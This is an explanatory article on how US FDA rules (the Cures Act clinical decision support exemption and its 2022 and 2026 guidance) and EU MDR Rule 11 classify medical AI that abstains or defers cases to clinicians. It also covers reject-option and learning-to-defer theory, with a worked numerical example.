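# How US and EU medical device rules treat AI that defers to a clinician

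## How medical AI defers, and how device law sorts software

Medical AI is software that uses a trained statistical model to help diagnose, predict or treat disease. It might read a chest X-ray, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or suggest a treatment. Some programs abstain, meaning they give no answer, when an image is too blurred to read or the model's confidence in its best answer is low. A program defers if it also passes the case to a named person, usually a clinician, who must then decide.

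An ordinary machine learning model returns a prediction for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces attempts to fix this, by letting the model decline to predict, back to 1970. The appeal in medicine is that a model can handle the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people.

Much of this software is a medical device in the United States and the European Union, and its maker must satisfy device law before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) administers that law in the US, and the main EU law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Both systems sort software by its purpose and how much harm it could do, so the legal effect of deferral depends on how it affects either one.

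### Three ways of handing a case back

A filter can reject an unsuitable input before the model runs, such as a blurred photograph or a child's scan submitted to a model trained on adults. Hendrickx and colleagues call this design a separated rejector. They list as merits that it works with any model and that anyone can see why no answer came back. But the filter has no access to the model's own mistakes, so it lets through a sharp, ordinary-looking image even when the model gets that image wrong.

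A program that abstains on low confidence first runs the model, then compares the model's confidence with a threshold and withholds the answer if the confidence is too low. This catches ambiguous cases, where two patients with the same recorded findings may have different diseases. More training data will not always help with those cases, because the fact that separates the two patients may be missing from the record. As Hendrickx and colleagues point out, the check depends on how good the confidence measure is, and a wrong answer given with high confidence passes. Some developers train the model and its reject option together, which can improve results but makes it impossible to separate their effects. This presumably makes it harder for an outside reviewer to establish why the system withheld an answer in a given case.

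A program can also escalate under a fixed rule. A symptom checker might send anyone who reports chest pain to a doctor, whatever the model computes. Because people write such rules in advance, regulators can read them and testers can try them. But a fixed rule will refer many patients who did not need a doctor, and it covers only the dangers its writers thought of. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), a test of language models on synthetic cases with missing information, concludes that real deployment would need explicit escalation criteria of some kind, along with human oversight.

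That paper also separates deferring from asking. If one missing laboratory value would settle the matter, it makes sense to request it. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for imaging software, which should query the clinician when a small correction is likely to resolve the case and defer when the case lies outside the range in which the software has been shown to work. A needless deferral can delay care and add to a clinician's workload. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* does not score any deferral as correct, because no clinically validated standard exists for when a deferral is appropriate.

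A single product can use all of these, but hand-offs triggered by a blurred image, an uncertain model and a dangerous symptom each need different evidence that they work.

### Coverage, selective risk and the two rules

Two numbers, coverage and selective risk, describe any program that abstains. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines both using a selection function g, which equals 1 when the program answers a case x and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g(x) over all patients, which is the share of cases the program answers. Selective risk is the program's error rate on those cases, measured as average loss.

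Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are reliable, also lowers selective risk, so neither figure means much alone. A program that answers only the easiest 5% of cases could have a very low selective risk and be of almost no use. Figures measured at one hospital also may not hold at another. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* recommends setting the threshold only after testing on outside data, and warns that the usual statistical guarantees assume new patients resemble the tested ones, which is less likely to be true at a new site.

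Where should the threshold sit? The classic answer is Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and an abstention cost c, a number between 0 and 1. If the model's most probable answer has probability p of being right, answering carries an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper whenever that exceeds c. The rule, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it for a model choosing among several classes, comes to this:

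Abstain when the highest class probability is below 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with c = 0.2, where the program answers only when its top probability is above 0.8. It treats probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way. When the top probability is exactly 1 − c, answering and deferring have the same expected loss.

The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model that reports 95% on answers that are right 85% of the time will answer too often. Someone also has to choose c by deciding how many abstentions are worth one error, which is difficult when the error is a missed cancer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses an alternative that avoids choosing c, in which the model answers as many cases as possible without exceeding a fixed maximum selective risk, say 2%. This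 may be the more natural form for regulation, since a maker can state a target error rate in advance and test against it.

Chow's rule has nothing in it about who receives the case. Abstaining costs c whether the next person along is a specialist or an exhausted junior doctor. Learning to defer, the approach that Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put on a firmer theoretical footing, brings that person into the calculation. Their total loss adds up the model's losses on the cases it answers and the expert's losses on the cases it hands over. To minimise it, the program should follow this rule:

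Defer when the clinician's expected loss plus the cost of asking is below the model's expected loss.

Either rule can defer a case that the other leaves with the model. Suppose the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and c = 0.2. Under Chow's rule, the model abstains. But if clinicians are right on only 65% of such cases, deferring would lead to more errors, so the learning-to-defer rule leaves the case with the model. Now suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right, clinicians have a 98% chance, and the penalty for asking them is 0.03. Under Chow's rule, the model answers. The learning-to-defer rule sends the case to a clinician, because the clinician's chance of error plus the penalty (0.02 + 0.03) is less than the model's chance of error (0.10).

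This refinement requires the developer to know how good the clinicians are, case by case. Mozannar and Sontag assume access to samples of the expert's past decisions. They also note that the expert may hold information the model lacks, which makes it harder to identify the cases worth deferring. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives a rule of the same form for one model passing cases to another. It describes the ideal version as a theoretical construct because it requires true probabilities, which nobody has, so every real system approximates it. The same principle applies when there are several possible recipients. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that the best choice is whichever action, answering or deferring to a particular expert, has the smallest expected error. Evidence from medicine is still at an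 early stage. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) report what they believe is the first test on medical images with real human readings. On their main dataset, the standard method did no better than the AI alone.

### A worked example

Suppose a program processes 1,000 patients' cases, answering 800 and deferring 200 to clinicians. The program makes 16 errors on its 800 cases, and the clinicians make 20 on their 200. Coverage is 80%, selective risk is 2% (16 out of 800), and the program and clinicians together make 36 errors.

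The program would make 56 errors if the hospital forced it to answer all 1,000 cases. It makes 16 of those on the 800 it already answers, so the other 40 would be among the 200 hard cases. The program would therefore be wrong on 20% of the hard cases, while the clinicians are wrong on 10%. Comparing the clinicians' 10% with the program's 2% on the 800 it answers is unfair, because the clinicians see only the cases the program deferred.

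The clinicians read 200 cases to prevent 20 errors, so ten readings prevent one error. On average, deferral is worthwhile if the penalty for one reading is less than a tenth of the penalty for an error. This is the learning-to-defer rule again, which requires 0.10 plus the penalty for asking to be below 0.20.

The measured benefit also depends on whose errors are counted. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) measures "risk reduction" by comparing errors among automatically accepted answers with the errors the model would make if it answered everything. Here errors fall from 56 to 16 on that measure, a cut of 71%. For patients, errors fall from 56 to 36, a cut of 36%, because the clinicians' 20 mistakes also count. The clinicians may make more mistakes than that if they know the AI has deferred. In an experiment described in *Selective Prediction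 Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained missed more true cases.

The 16 errors among the 800 answered cases are the difficult ones for a regulator, because the program gave those answers with high confidence and nothing distinguishes them from the 784 correct ones. Nobody checks the 800 unless the workflow requires it. In Mozannar and Sontag's setup, the classifier makes the final decision whenever the program does not defer. A hospital could instead have a clinician read all 1,000 cases and treat each deferral as a warning. The safeguards would then be different even though the software and the threshold were the same. An autonomous device is one whose output people act on without a clinician first interpreting the case. The program in the example is autonomous for the 800 cases it answers but not for the 200 it defers.

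### What makes software a medical device

Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if, among other criteria, its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Section 520(o) excludes some software from this definition: programs for hospital administration, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and decision support for clinicians that meets four criteria.

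The remaining software is legally a device, though the FDA does not police all of it. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper that sets no policy, describes a spectrum. Products outside the device definition are at one end. Low-risk devices under enforcement discretion, such as reminders for patients with chronic diseases, are in the middle. Enforcement discretion means that the agency chooses for now not to enforce device requirements that do apply. The devices on which the agency concentrates are at the other end, including software that analyses an individual patient's data and gives a clinician a specific output for diagnosis or treatment. Most software that would ever need to defer is probably in this last group.

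The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, names software in its definition of a device. Its list of medical purposes includes prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and treatment, so a program that only estimates a future risk can qualify as a device.

Both definitions depend on intention, so the manufacturer's statement of intended use (in the EU, intended purpose) largely determines whether the product is a device, which class it falls into and what the evidence must show. For example, a model that recognises tumours in biopsy images is a device if the company sells it for diagnosing patients, but probably not if the company sells it only for training medical professionals.

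The EU and US determine a product's intended use somewhat differently. The EU definition relies on the manufacturer's own materials: the label, instructions for use, promotional claims and clinical evaluation. US regulations rely on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, and the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution can be evidence of that intent. A disclaimer on the box is therefore not conclusive in the US if the design suggests a different use. The FDA raises this problem for generative AI, which may produce output beyond its stated use. For example, a program sold to summarise a consultation might insert a diagnosis that the doctor never raised.

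For software that defers, the statement of intended use is also the natural place to specify which patients the program covers, which inputs it accepts, and who handles the cases it defers.

### Risk classes and routes to market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes, with regulatory control increasing from class I to class III. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* states that most class I devices are exempt from review before sale, most class II devices need a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and most class III devices need premarket approval.

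These routes have different requirements. In a 510(k), according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a comparable device already legally on the market. The comparison covers intended use, technology and, where necessary, performance tests. Premarket approval, the most stringent route, requires valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use. The De Novo route lies between them. It is for novel devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate, and for which general controls, alone or with special controls written for that type of device, give enough assurance of safety and effectiveness.

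De Novo matters because a device can be placed in a higher class just for being new. If the FDA finds that a device is not substantially equivalent to any class I or II predicate, the device needs premarket approval unless it is eligible for De Novo. A program that does alone what earlier programs did only under a clinician's supervision may well have no predicate. The FDA lists care delivered directly to patients with little or no professional oversight among the new intended uses that will need new kinds of evidence.

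The European Union sorts medical devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III, using the rules in Annex VIII of the MDR. Rule 11 classifies software, mainly by the decisions it informs. The Medical Device Coordination Group's official *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025) helps manufacturers apply the rules but is not binding.

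| Class | What the maker must do before sale |
|---|---|
| US class I, lowest risk | Usually no premarket submission; general controls such as registration and labelling still apply |
| US class II, moderate risk | Usually a 510(k); De Novo if there is no predicate |
| US class III, highest risk | Premarket approval |
| EU class I | Declare conformity itself, in most cases without a notified body |
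| EU class IIa | Notified body assessment, with technical files sampled for each category of devices |
| EU class IIb | Notified body assessment, usually with technical files sampled for each generic device group |
| EU class III | The strictest notified body assessment |

The US and EU also differ in who checks a device, which the table does not show. In the US a government agency decides on the application, while in the EU a notified body does most of this work for the higher classes. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that public authorities have designated to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses which notified body to approach but may not apply to two at once for the same assessment. If the manufacturer and the notified body disagree about the class, a national authority decides. The MDR requires a clinical evaluation as part of showing conformity, and none of its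 routes rests on substantial equivalence in the way a 510(k) does. It also relaxes most requirements for devices that a hospital makes and uses in-house if, among other conditions, the hospital shows that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. A hospital that builds its own deferring model could fall under that provision.

For EU software, the line between class I and class IIa matters most because it usually determines whether anyone outside the manufacturer examines the product before sale. In the US, the comparable line is between decision support that is not a device and software that needs a 510(k) or a more demanding review.

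There are three competing views of what makes such software safe. In the first, the safeguard is a clinician who can check the basis for each recommendation and does not rely mainly on the program. The US exemption for decision support follows this view. The second holds that the law should regulate software for the function it performs, whatever the clinician does afterwards, which is closer to the EU's approach under Rule 11. The third would let software decide alone within limits that its maker has tested and a regulator has accepted, and hand all other cases to a clinician. Regulators follow this view when they authorise autonomous devices.

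## The case for relying on clinician review, and the US exemption built on it

A doctor using a treatment guideline can look up the trials behind it, notice that the patient differs from the people in those trials, and choose a different treatment. The FDA does not review the guideline before doctors use it. Supporters of clinician review think software should also be exempt from FDA review if a clinician can check its advice in the same way.

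Congress wrote a version of this view into the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. The Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, removing some clinical decision support (CDS) from the definition of a device. CDS is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. The central condition is that a professional can "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and so need not rely primarily on them. The FDA calls software that qualifies Non-Device CDS, and its maker needs no 510(k), De Novo request or premarket approval.

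### The argument from professional judgment

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, has argued for a broad exemption both in office and since. According to AONL's *FDA issues guidance on its digital health regulatory policies* (2017), he said the agency's first draft guidance generally excluded software if a health care provider or a patient could review the basis for its recommendations. In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025), Gottlieb argues that Congress meant to regulate digital tools by their clinical use, not by how sophisticated their analysis is or where their data come from. He would not require premarket review for a tool that adds to the information a clinician has and does not diagnose or treat on its own.

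Gottlieb worries most about software that companies decide not to build. He writes that many makers of electronic medical records deliberately left out analytical features that would have triggered costly and uncertain regulation. This was manageable while such features were narrow, because other companies could sell them as modules that the FDA reviewed separately. But an AI model that draws on the whole record is harder to sell as a module. If building it into the record makes it a device, Gottlieb expects some companies to leave it out, and clinicians would lose a tool that could make care safer.

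Gottlieb supports this with a study in which ChatGPT-4 showed better clinical reasoning than the participating physicians, but access to it did not significantly improve the physicians' decisions. He attributes this partly to the chatbot being in a separate portal, outside the patient's record. He may be right, but the result also casts doubt on physicians' judgment as a safeguard, because physicians who gained little from advice better than their own may also be poor at spotting worse advice.

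Gottlieb also warns that adding AI could turn an entire medical record system into a device, which seems overstated. The September 2022 guidance he was criticising, transcribed in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), already covered products that combine device and non-device functions, and the FDA planned to assess the device function under a separate policy. He would still keep oversight. Under his proposal, companies that make record systems could sell these AI tools once they met FDA criteria for design and validation, and the FDA would then use evidence from practice to verify that the tools improve decisions.

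The American Hospital Association (AHA), another supporter, told the FDA that the agency's draft reading of the law could subject many existing algorithms to the approval process and slow the development of new ones. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* cites pilot studies for the claim that AI tools could cut clinician burnout by 30% and diagnostic errors by 20%, though pilots are a weak basis for forecasts about a whole health system. Some supporters also have money at stake. Healthcare Dive noted that Gottlieb was a partner at a venture capital firm and sat on the boards of Illumina and Tempus AI when he published his 2025 article.

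The argument is strongest for simple software such as a drug allergy alert. The doctor can check the alert in seconds against the patient's record and the drug's label, so a premarket review would probably add little. The argument is weaker for the software that interests Gottlieb most, which combines many kinds of data to produce insights that clinicians might otherwise miss. A clinician who could not have reached a conclusion unaided may also struggle to check it. Gottlieb's article has no data comparing the safety of exempt and reviewed software.

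### Which data the software may use

A program is Non-Device CDS only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E). Each concerns what its maker intends:

1. The program does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
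3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), pairs Criterion 1, which lists the kinds of data that make software a device, with Criterion 2, which lists the kinds that Non-Device CDS may use. The line between them mostly separates raw data from findings that a person or an authorised test has already produced, as these FDA examples show.

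| Subject | Permitted input | Input that makes the software a device |
|---|---|---|
| Breast imaging | A radiologist's report of a suspicious lesion | The image itself |
| Blood glucose | A single laboratory result | Readings from a continuous monitor |
| Heart rhythm | A report in which a professional noted atrial fibrillation | Five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable monitor |
| Tumour genetics | The result of an FDA-authorised mutation test | A file of variants from a gene sequencer |

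The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, which is a large exception to the case for relying on clinician review. A radiologist can independently check the software's output against the same X-ray, but the software is still a device. The FDA also counts a photograph taken for a non-medical purpose as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical one. So most programs that read scans, slides or skin photographs cannot use the exemption, however good their explanations are.

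The line is less clear for repeated measurements. The FDA counts hourly readings of oxygen level and heart rate as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. It does not count routine vital signs from separate visits as a pattern. It accepts a tool that uses the average number of steps a patient with chronic lung disease walks each day, even though that average comes from many measurements. The agency acknowledges a continuum and uses examples to mark the boundary.

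Permitted information must also be accepted as relevant to the patient's care. In 2022 the FDA limited it to the kind of information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Since January 2026, less commonly discussed information can also qualify if well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed literature or clinical guidelines, support its relevance. A tool that predicts heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a standard blood test meets this requirement. If its maker adds genetic variants with no established relevance, the tool becomes a device that the FDA will oversee. This probably limits machine learning more than older software, because part of machine learning's appeal is that it can find predictors nobody has yet established.

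### Who receives the advice, and in what form

Under Criterion 3, the software must advise a health care professional. The FDA's definition includes nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and technologists as well as physicians. Software that advises patients or their caregivers remains a device.

The FDA also excludes from the exemption software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", but it accepts software that offers options, including ranked ones. For example, a program may take a recorded diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and give the doctor a ranked list of treatments. A program that searches the record for signs of sepsis and sounds an alarm does not qualify, because the alarm is a specific diagnostic output. The FDA also accepts reminders about cancer screening, warnings about drug interactions and alerts about duplicate test orders.

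### What a clinician needs in order to check

Criterion 4, on independent review, is the core of the exemption. To meet it, the FDA recommends that makers disclose four things:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it covers
- the medical information it needs, with plain instructions on how to obtain the data, why they matter and how good they must be
- how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that a clinician can judge whether it suits their own patients
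- relevant information about the particular patient and "other knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values

Makers can put the first three in the labelling. The fourth has to appear in the software's output, because it changes from patient to patient. In one FDA example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient matches practice-guideline criteria and reports whether any expected information was missing from the record. The step-counting tool for lung disease warns the clinician about days without data and large day-to-day swings. These warnings resemble the input filters described earlier, except that the software still gives an answer and the clinician decides how much the problem matters. All the FDA's examples of unknowns concern the input data. A maker could presumably also report the model's confidence, but the agency does not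 mention it.

The FDA applies these recommendations however complex or proprietary the software is. It also asks makers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the reader. Some makers may need usability tests to find out whether their explanations work. Makers can use another method if it still lets a professional independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

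One of the FDA's examples of software that does not qualify for the exemption reads a patient's medical record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. Its labelling describes the purpose, users, patients and outputs. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. The FDA still considers the software a device, for three reasons. The doctor cannot tell which information the software took from the record or the radiologist's report. The maker does not show whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. And the software does not identify the main variables behind its recommendation. A large training set and a good summary result are not enough, because a doctor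 cannot use them to judge whether the advice fits a particular patient.

The other tool ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It does not qualify for the exemption because it does not give the doctor the full study reports, identify the studies closest to the patient or point out warnings on the drugs' labels. The FDA's list of acceptable software includes a very similar tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs from a database of clinical studies. This tool supplies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the closest matches and shows the drug warnings. A bad ranking from the chemotherapy tool could be at least as harmful, but only the depression tool is a device. Supporters of clinician review see this as the right result, because disclosure allows the doctor to catch a bad ranking. Someone who thinks the law should depend on potential harm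 would object.

The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails Criterion 4 because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, even if that basis is disclosed. The agency links this to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, either by following wrong advice or by failing to act when no prompt appears. The agency says urgency makes this bias worse. It also considers the software's level of automation but gives no threshold for it.

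### From the 2022 guidance to January 2026

The FDA issued drafts of its CDS guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* explains that the final version significantly narrowed the exemption in the 2019 draft, and several types of software no longer qualified. The National Law Review reported that the FDA also dropped the draft's middle category, which covered device software for which the agency had planned not to enforce its rules.

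Supporters of the exemption objected to the FDA's guidance. Brad Thompson, a regulatory attorney, attacked its addition of time-critical decisions, as McCarty (2022) reported in *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. None of the exemption's four criteria mentions time. The FDA reasons that a clinician with no time to review a recommendation will rely on it, which seems a fair inference from the wording on independent review. Senator Bill Cassidy said in April 2024 that the guidance deviated unacceptably from the Cures Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*.

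On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 version. Commissioner Martin Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

The most important change concerns software that gives a single answer. In 2022 the FDA held that any specific output, including a risk score for a specific disease, failed Criterion 3, on recommendations. It reasoned that people are more likely to accept a single answer without checking it than to accept one item on a list. Under the 2026 guidance a single output still fails, so the software is still legally a device, but the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other part of the test. The 2026 guidance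 drops the argument about single answers and automation bias without offering evidence against it.

The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of similar tools. It will not police software that:

- predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but it will if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours
- recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms and medical history, but it will if the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection
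- assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, but it will if the pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment
- estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but it will if the software predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements

The National Law Review points out that the FDA's guidance has no test for deciding when only one option is appropriate. The guidance's examples suggest a loose reading. They include antibiotics, although several may be reasonable for the same patient, and a risk score, which is not an option at all. In another example, software names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable and otherwise lists several. Presumably the software estimates how improbable they are, so its confidence would determine whether the doctor sees one diagnosis or a list.

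The FDA also changed how it treats software for time-critical use. In 2022 such software failed both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4, but it now fails only Criterion 4, as two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The 6 January version still had a stray reference to time-critical decisions under Criterion 3, which the FDA removed in a corrected version on 29 January. The change probably affects few outcomes, because software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt. A sepsis alarm, for example, is still a device. But the reasoning is tidier, because urgency can stop a doctor from checking a recommendation but doesn't change whether the software is making one.

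The FDA also made smaller changes that ease disclosure. In 2022 it recommended that makers summarise the logic or methods behind the algorithm. It now recommends that they summarise the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user, and treats including the logic as optional. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes a much stronger emphasis on usability. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes much of the rest as a reframing of the FDA's earlier interpretations.

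The January guidance still appears to be in force, as the FDA lists it as the final version. The main development since then is a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which the FDA (2026) published on 18 August to gather views on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and monitoring. It changes no rules. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's approach would judge a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. This would make the clinician's role a matter of degree, whereas software either qualifies for the 2016 exemption or does not. The Chamber supports the approach but wants the FDA to apply it only to software that meets the legal definition of a device. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

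Gottlieb has since proposed a different approach for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he thinks Congress should create a separate framework for these models, which would regulate them but not as commercial devices.

### Objections and replies

The FDA's guidance does not define "time-critical". Its examples treat a 24-hour prediction as time-critical and a 90-day prediction as not. The FDA also treats a tool that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without stating how far ahead it predicts. Yet it exempts standard order sets for admitting patients to critical care, and a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, though both could be urgent. Any fixed number of hours would seem arbitrary, because the time a doctor needs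 depends on how hard the recommendation is to check. A familiar rule may take seconds, while a statistical prediction may take much longer. But without a cutoff, makers have to guess how the FDA will treat predictions between a day and three months ahead, a range that includes many useful predictions about patients.

Guidance is also not law, and it binds neither the public nor the FDA. The agency tightened its reading of the statute in 2022 and relaxed it in 2026 without any change in the statute's four criteria. A company that relies on the single-answer policy is selling a device without meeting the requirements for devices, and its position could worsen if a future commissioner withdrew the policy. Guidance does allow the FDA to correct a mistake within weeks, as it did in January, and a company can propose another way of meeting the statute. Congress also allowed the Secretary of Health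 and Human Services to withdraw the exemption, after notice and a period for comment, from a software function that would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA can narrow the exemption through guidance, as it did in 2022, without such an order from the Secretary.

The exemption does not cover software for patients. In 2017 Gottlieb's FDA was willing to extend similar treatment to software whose basis a patient could review, but the 2022 guidance dropped patient and caregiver software from its scope. The 2026 version refers makers of such software to the FDA's other digital health policies, under which the agency may choose not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk tools. This is consistent with the case for clinician review, which relies on a trained professional as the safeguard, because most patients cannot assess a clinical study. But it means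 that software for patients cannot qualify for the exemption, however simple its recommendation and however clearly it explains the basis.

The deepest objection is that Criterion 4 depends on what the maker intends, not on what clinicians do. A program can qualify because its design and labelling allow a doctor to check each recommendation, even if most doctors accept its advice without checking it. The FDA does not recommend that makers measure how often clinicians catch the software's errors. The closest it comes is recommending usability testing to some developers. Supporters can reply that a maker cannot control what happens in a clinic, and that employers, licensing boards and courts already deal with careless doctors. Gottlieb goes further and argues that the legal test should be how software presents its analysis, not how clinicians then use it. But the statute refers to both, since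 the maker must enable clinicians to review the advice and must not intend them to rely primarily on it. The FDA's concern with automation bias is also about what clinicians do. If they rarely check recommendations even when they have the time and the information, the exemption removes the regulator's review and leaves little in its place.

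## The case for classing software by the decision it informs, and the EU rules

Supporters of the second view judge the safety of medical software by what happens to the patient if the software is wrong, rather than by what the clinician is supposed to do. If a program misses a stroke, the patient may end up disabled, whether the doctor had no time to look at the scan, forgot to, or looked and agreed with the program. Supporters therefore think that software informing more serious decisions should be examined more closely before sale, and that a clinician's check may lower the risk but should not remove the oversight. EU law largely takes this approach, although official guidance also takes the clinician's role into account.

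### The argument from harm

Software mostly cannot hurt a patient directly, as a scanner can with too much radiation. The Medical Device Coordination Group explains that the danger from software is often indirect and comes from incorrect, incomplete or late information. The natural way to measure that danger is by the decision that depends on the information. A wrong number matters much more if it determines who gets a drug to dissolve a clot than if it only moves the date of a check-up. Lateness matters especially for software that defers, because it can delay a patient's care without giving a wrong answer, for example by holding a stroke scan for twenty minutes before passing it to a doctor.

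Classing software by the decision it informs is also more practical, because a product has to be classified before hospitals start using it. Whoever classifies it can find out then what the software is for and how bad a wrong decision would be. Nobody can know yet whether the doctors at a particular hospital will check its output, or how many patients they will have waiting when they do. An exemption that relies on clinician review therefore depends on predicting the behaviour of people the maker does not employ and the regulator will never meet.

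A careless doctor harms that doctor's own patients, but a flaw in a widely used program also recurs at every hospital that installs it. A clinician who sees a few dozen of the program's answers may never notice the flaw, while an assessor with test results from thousands of patients is more likely to find it.

In the FDA's examples, a tool that ranks chemotherapy drugs is exempt, but one that ranks depression treatments is a device. Classing software by harm would also avoid this odd result, because the cancer tool would get at least as much scrutiny as the depression tool.

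A weakness in the argument is that a rule based only on severity doesn't account for how often clinicians catch a program's errors. If they caught nine out of ten, patients would suffer roughly a tenth of the harm. Supporters can reply that a maker who relies on clinicians to catch errors should have to show that they do, as part of the evidence for the device. This seems a good reply, but only if assessors ask for that evidence.

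### Rule 11, clause by clause

Rule 11 is binding law. The Medical Device Coordination Group divides it into three parts, 11a, 11b and 11c.

Rule 11a covers software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The class depends on what those decisions may cause:

| What the decision may cause | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or an irreversible deterioration in a person's health | III |
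| A serious deterioration in a person's health, or a surgical intervention | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

Rule 11b puts software that monitors physiological processes in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. Rule 11c puts all other software in class I.

Rule 11a applies regardless of who takes the decision, so the same wording covers a program that advises a consultant and one that advises a patient. Its thresholds depend on what a decision may cause, not how often. Read literally, this is severe, because almost any wrong decision about a serious illness could kill someone. A May 2025 draft of the group's revised guidance softened the test by reserving the higher classes for cases in which a decision based on incorrect information was "reasonably likely" to have such an impact.

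The group reads the opening words of Rule 11a very broadly. It regards informing decisions as characteristic of all medical device software, including programs that estimate the risk of developing a disease, which leaves little for class I. One of its few class I examples is an app for people trying to conceive, which shows a red light on fertile days, a green light on infertile days, and a yellow light while it is still learning or the user's cycle is fluctuating. The yellow light is in effect an abstention, but the app's class depends on its purpose, not on that feature. If the maker sold the same app for contraception, it would be class IIb under a different rule.

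Rule 11b has a limited role because most monitoring software also informs decisions and so falls under Rule 11a. The group applies 11b to software that only monitors. Software for continuous surveillance of breathing or heart rate in intensive care is class IIb, while software that takes the same readings at a routine check-up or at home is class IIa.

If several rules apply to a product, the strictest one determines its class. The group gives the example of software that controls a laser scanner and analyses its images for melanoma. The scanner is class IIa, and software that only controlled it would be too. But this software also diagnoses cancer, which puts it in class III under Rule 11. Software that works mainly on data from laboratory tests comes under a separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics instead of Rule 11. That regulation's classes run from A to D, and a program that sorts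 cervical smears into normal and suspicious is class C.

### How the official guidance applies the thresholds

The group's guidance turns Rule 11a into a grid. It borrows the grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, which published a framework for software risk in 2014. One side of the grid is the patient's condition, and the other is the significance of the software's information to the decision. The group suggests these classes:

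| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

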